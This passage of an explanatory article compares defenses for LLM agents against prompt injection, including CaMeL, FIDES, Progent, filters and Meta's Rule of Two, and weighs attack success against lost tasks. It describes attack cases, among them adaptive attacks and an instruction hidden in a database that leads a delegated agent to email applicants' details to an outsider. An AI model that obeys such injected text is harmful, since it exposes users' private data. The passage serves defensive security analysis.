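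In the reported tests, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of rules, which constantly block the basic agent because it reads everything directly. Averaged over the four environments, the undefended agent completed about 84% of tasks and FIDES about 50%. The gap narrowed with o1, a stronger reasoning model that was better at using the variables.

Some of the lost tasks can't be recovered with a better model. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks them by design. In the banking and Slack environments, more than 40% of tasks depend on what the agent finds while working.

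CaMeL completes fewer ordinary tasks than Progent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo and found that none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Progent completed 59 and let at least 20 attacks through. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its task success in the banking environment. They also point out that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound, and they built a system with machine-checked proofs. Attacks on their system still succeeded in 2 of the 1,296 runs that included one.

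These defenses can also use many more tokens. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a version of CaMeL added 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent, and a version of FIDES added 29.6 times. FIDES sends the whole history back to its planner at every step, while CaMeL plans once.

### Tests with newer models and attackers who adapt

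AgentDojo's original attacks no longer reveal much about the newest models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that none of 949 attacks on an extended version succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.5, but they warn that stronger attacks might still work. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) supports the warning. None of the selected original attacks succeeded against a recent model, but 17.5% of newly generated ones did. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%, with task success of 27.5%. With a filter that uses a language model to clean incoming text, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and task success stayed at 90%, so a developer could reasonably prefer the filter for low-stakes work.

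That preference is less safe against an attacker who learns from failures. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote each attack up to six times, given only the success rate of each version. A filter called PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. They succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 52.4% against the undefended agent. Across the models tested, Progent lowered task success by at most 7 percentage points. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it lowered task success the most on four of the five models.

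| Design | Test | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024, GPT-4o | 47.7% | 7.5% | No clear loss unless under attack |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent | Ma and colleagues, adaptive attacks, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 7.7% | Down by at most 7 points |
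| FIDES | Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | 152 attacks | 0 attacks | Down from about 84% to 50% |
| CaMeL | *The Devil is in the Context*, new attacks | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% completed |

The rows come from different attacks, models and versions of the tests, so they show the trade-off better than they rank the designs.

Unlike the other studies, *INFUSE* (2026) found almost no statistically significant reduction in attacks when it tested Progent and a CaMeL-style control on five models. Progent also cut task success by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with task data. *INFUSE* adapted both designs to work on the shell, the tool through which an agent runs typed commands, and limits its conclusion to those adaptations. A likely explanation is that a single shell tool can do almost anything, so rules about tool names and arguments do little to restrict it. If so, a coding agent needs the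 sandbox more than this kind of policy.

All these figures come from simulated accounts. When Shi and colleagues connected Progent to real agent software, including LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, attacks again succeeded around 1% of the time, but they still tested it on AgentDojo's tasks rather than in a product with customers.

### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL's separation can fail when one agent delegates to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinator gets job applicants' details from a database agent and asks a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database had no effect on the database agent or the coordinator, because neither planner saw it. But the coordinator put the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's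 planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

CaMeL assumes that whatever arrives as the user's request is trustworthy, which is false when the "user" is another agent passing on text it has read. Script gadgets defeat some nonce policies in much the same way, by exploiting trusted code.

The researchers fixed this by giving agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output, and the contents of the data channel never reach the receiving planner. Parameterized queries protect databases the same way. Across five models, average attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with the fix. The researchers had switched off all of CaMeL's policies, so these figures measure only the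 effect of separating planning from reading.

On a second benchmark of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the repair lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models may therefore lose less task success under the strict designs, although they can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

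### Meta's Rule of Two and the design patterns

A developer who can't build something like CaMeL can still decide which abilities to combine in an agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties: an agent can process untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Meta advises that an agent have no more than two of these in a session until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision.

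The list resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last item also includes changing things, so it covers the deleted mail and the unwanted payment as well as the stolen bank statement.

Meta gives three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, it could work in a test environment with no private data, or it could read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. For most users, only the third is useful, and it needs either a policy like Progent's or a person's approval.

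An agent's access may also change partway through a session. It could first research on the open web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening the company's internal systems. An instruction it picked up on the web might still mislead it, but the agent could no longer send anything out.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, its developers must make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents limited to certain kinds of work.

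People want agents for work that needs all three properties, which makes a strict rule inconvenient. For example, reading a supplier's invoice and paying it involves untrusted text, a bank account and a payment. Ma and colleagues found that the requests people leave most open are also the easiest to attack, so a strict rule gives up the most convenience where the danger is greatest. Fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user told the agent to do whatever some document said, and in 43.3% when the user spelled out the action and its details.

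Meta admits that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as an agent working in the background with nobody available to approve its actions. It also warns that users may confirm warnings blindly, as approval fatigue among Claude Code users suggests. Approval works better when requests are rare and contain something the user can judge. A user can judge "Pay €4,000 to an account you have never used", but may not be able to judge a request to approve a familiar-looking address. Meta is researching whether a second model could supervise the agent instead, which would make that part of the protection probabilistic again.

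### Why these policies are harder to write than a CSP

A website's developers can write one CSP for all their visitors, because the site's own scripts are the same for everyone or at least come from the same code. The browser can also recognize those scripts by their nonces.

The email assistant needs a different policy for each request, and nothing in the mail marks which sentences the user would want the assistant to follow. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that legitimate and malicious reasons to grant a permission can arrive in the same batch of email.

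CaMeL and FIDES use the text's origin in place of the missing marker. They treat the user's own request like a script with a nonce and everything else as data. This rule is workable, but it can't express that the user wants a particular stranger's invoice paid, so either the user has to approve the payment or the developer has to write an exception that an attacker may also be able to use. Telling the agent to follow every instruction in a document is close to adding 'unsafe-inline'.

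It is also unclear who should write the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes Progent's hand-written policies as error-prone, even though Progent has tools for checking them. The CaMeL team counts writing and maintaining policies among the main burdens of its own system. Willison has worked in the field for two decades and still finds security policies difficult, so he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about them. He hopes for good defaults behind a clear interface.

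Good defaults are most realistic for an agent with one job. A company whose agent only answers questions about deliveries can list the agent's few tools, let it read one customer's orders and forbid it to send anything except a reply to that customer. The policy would stay the same from one request to the next, as a CSP does. A general assistant's developers can't know in advance whether a request will be to summarize the mail, pay a bill or write to someone new.
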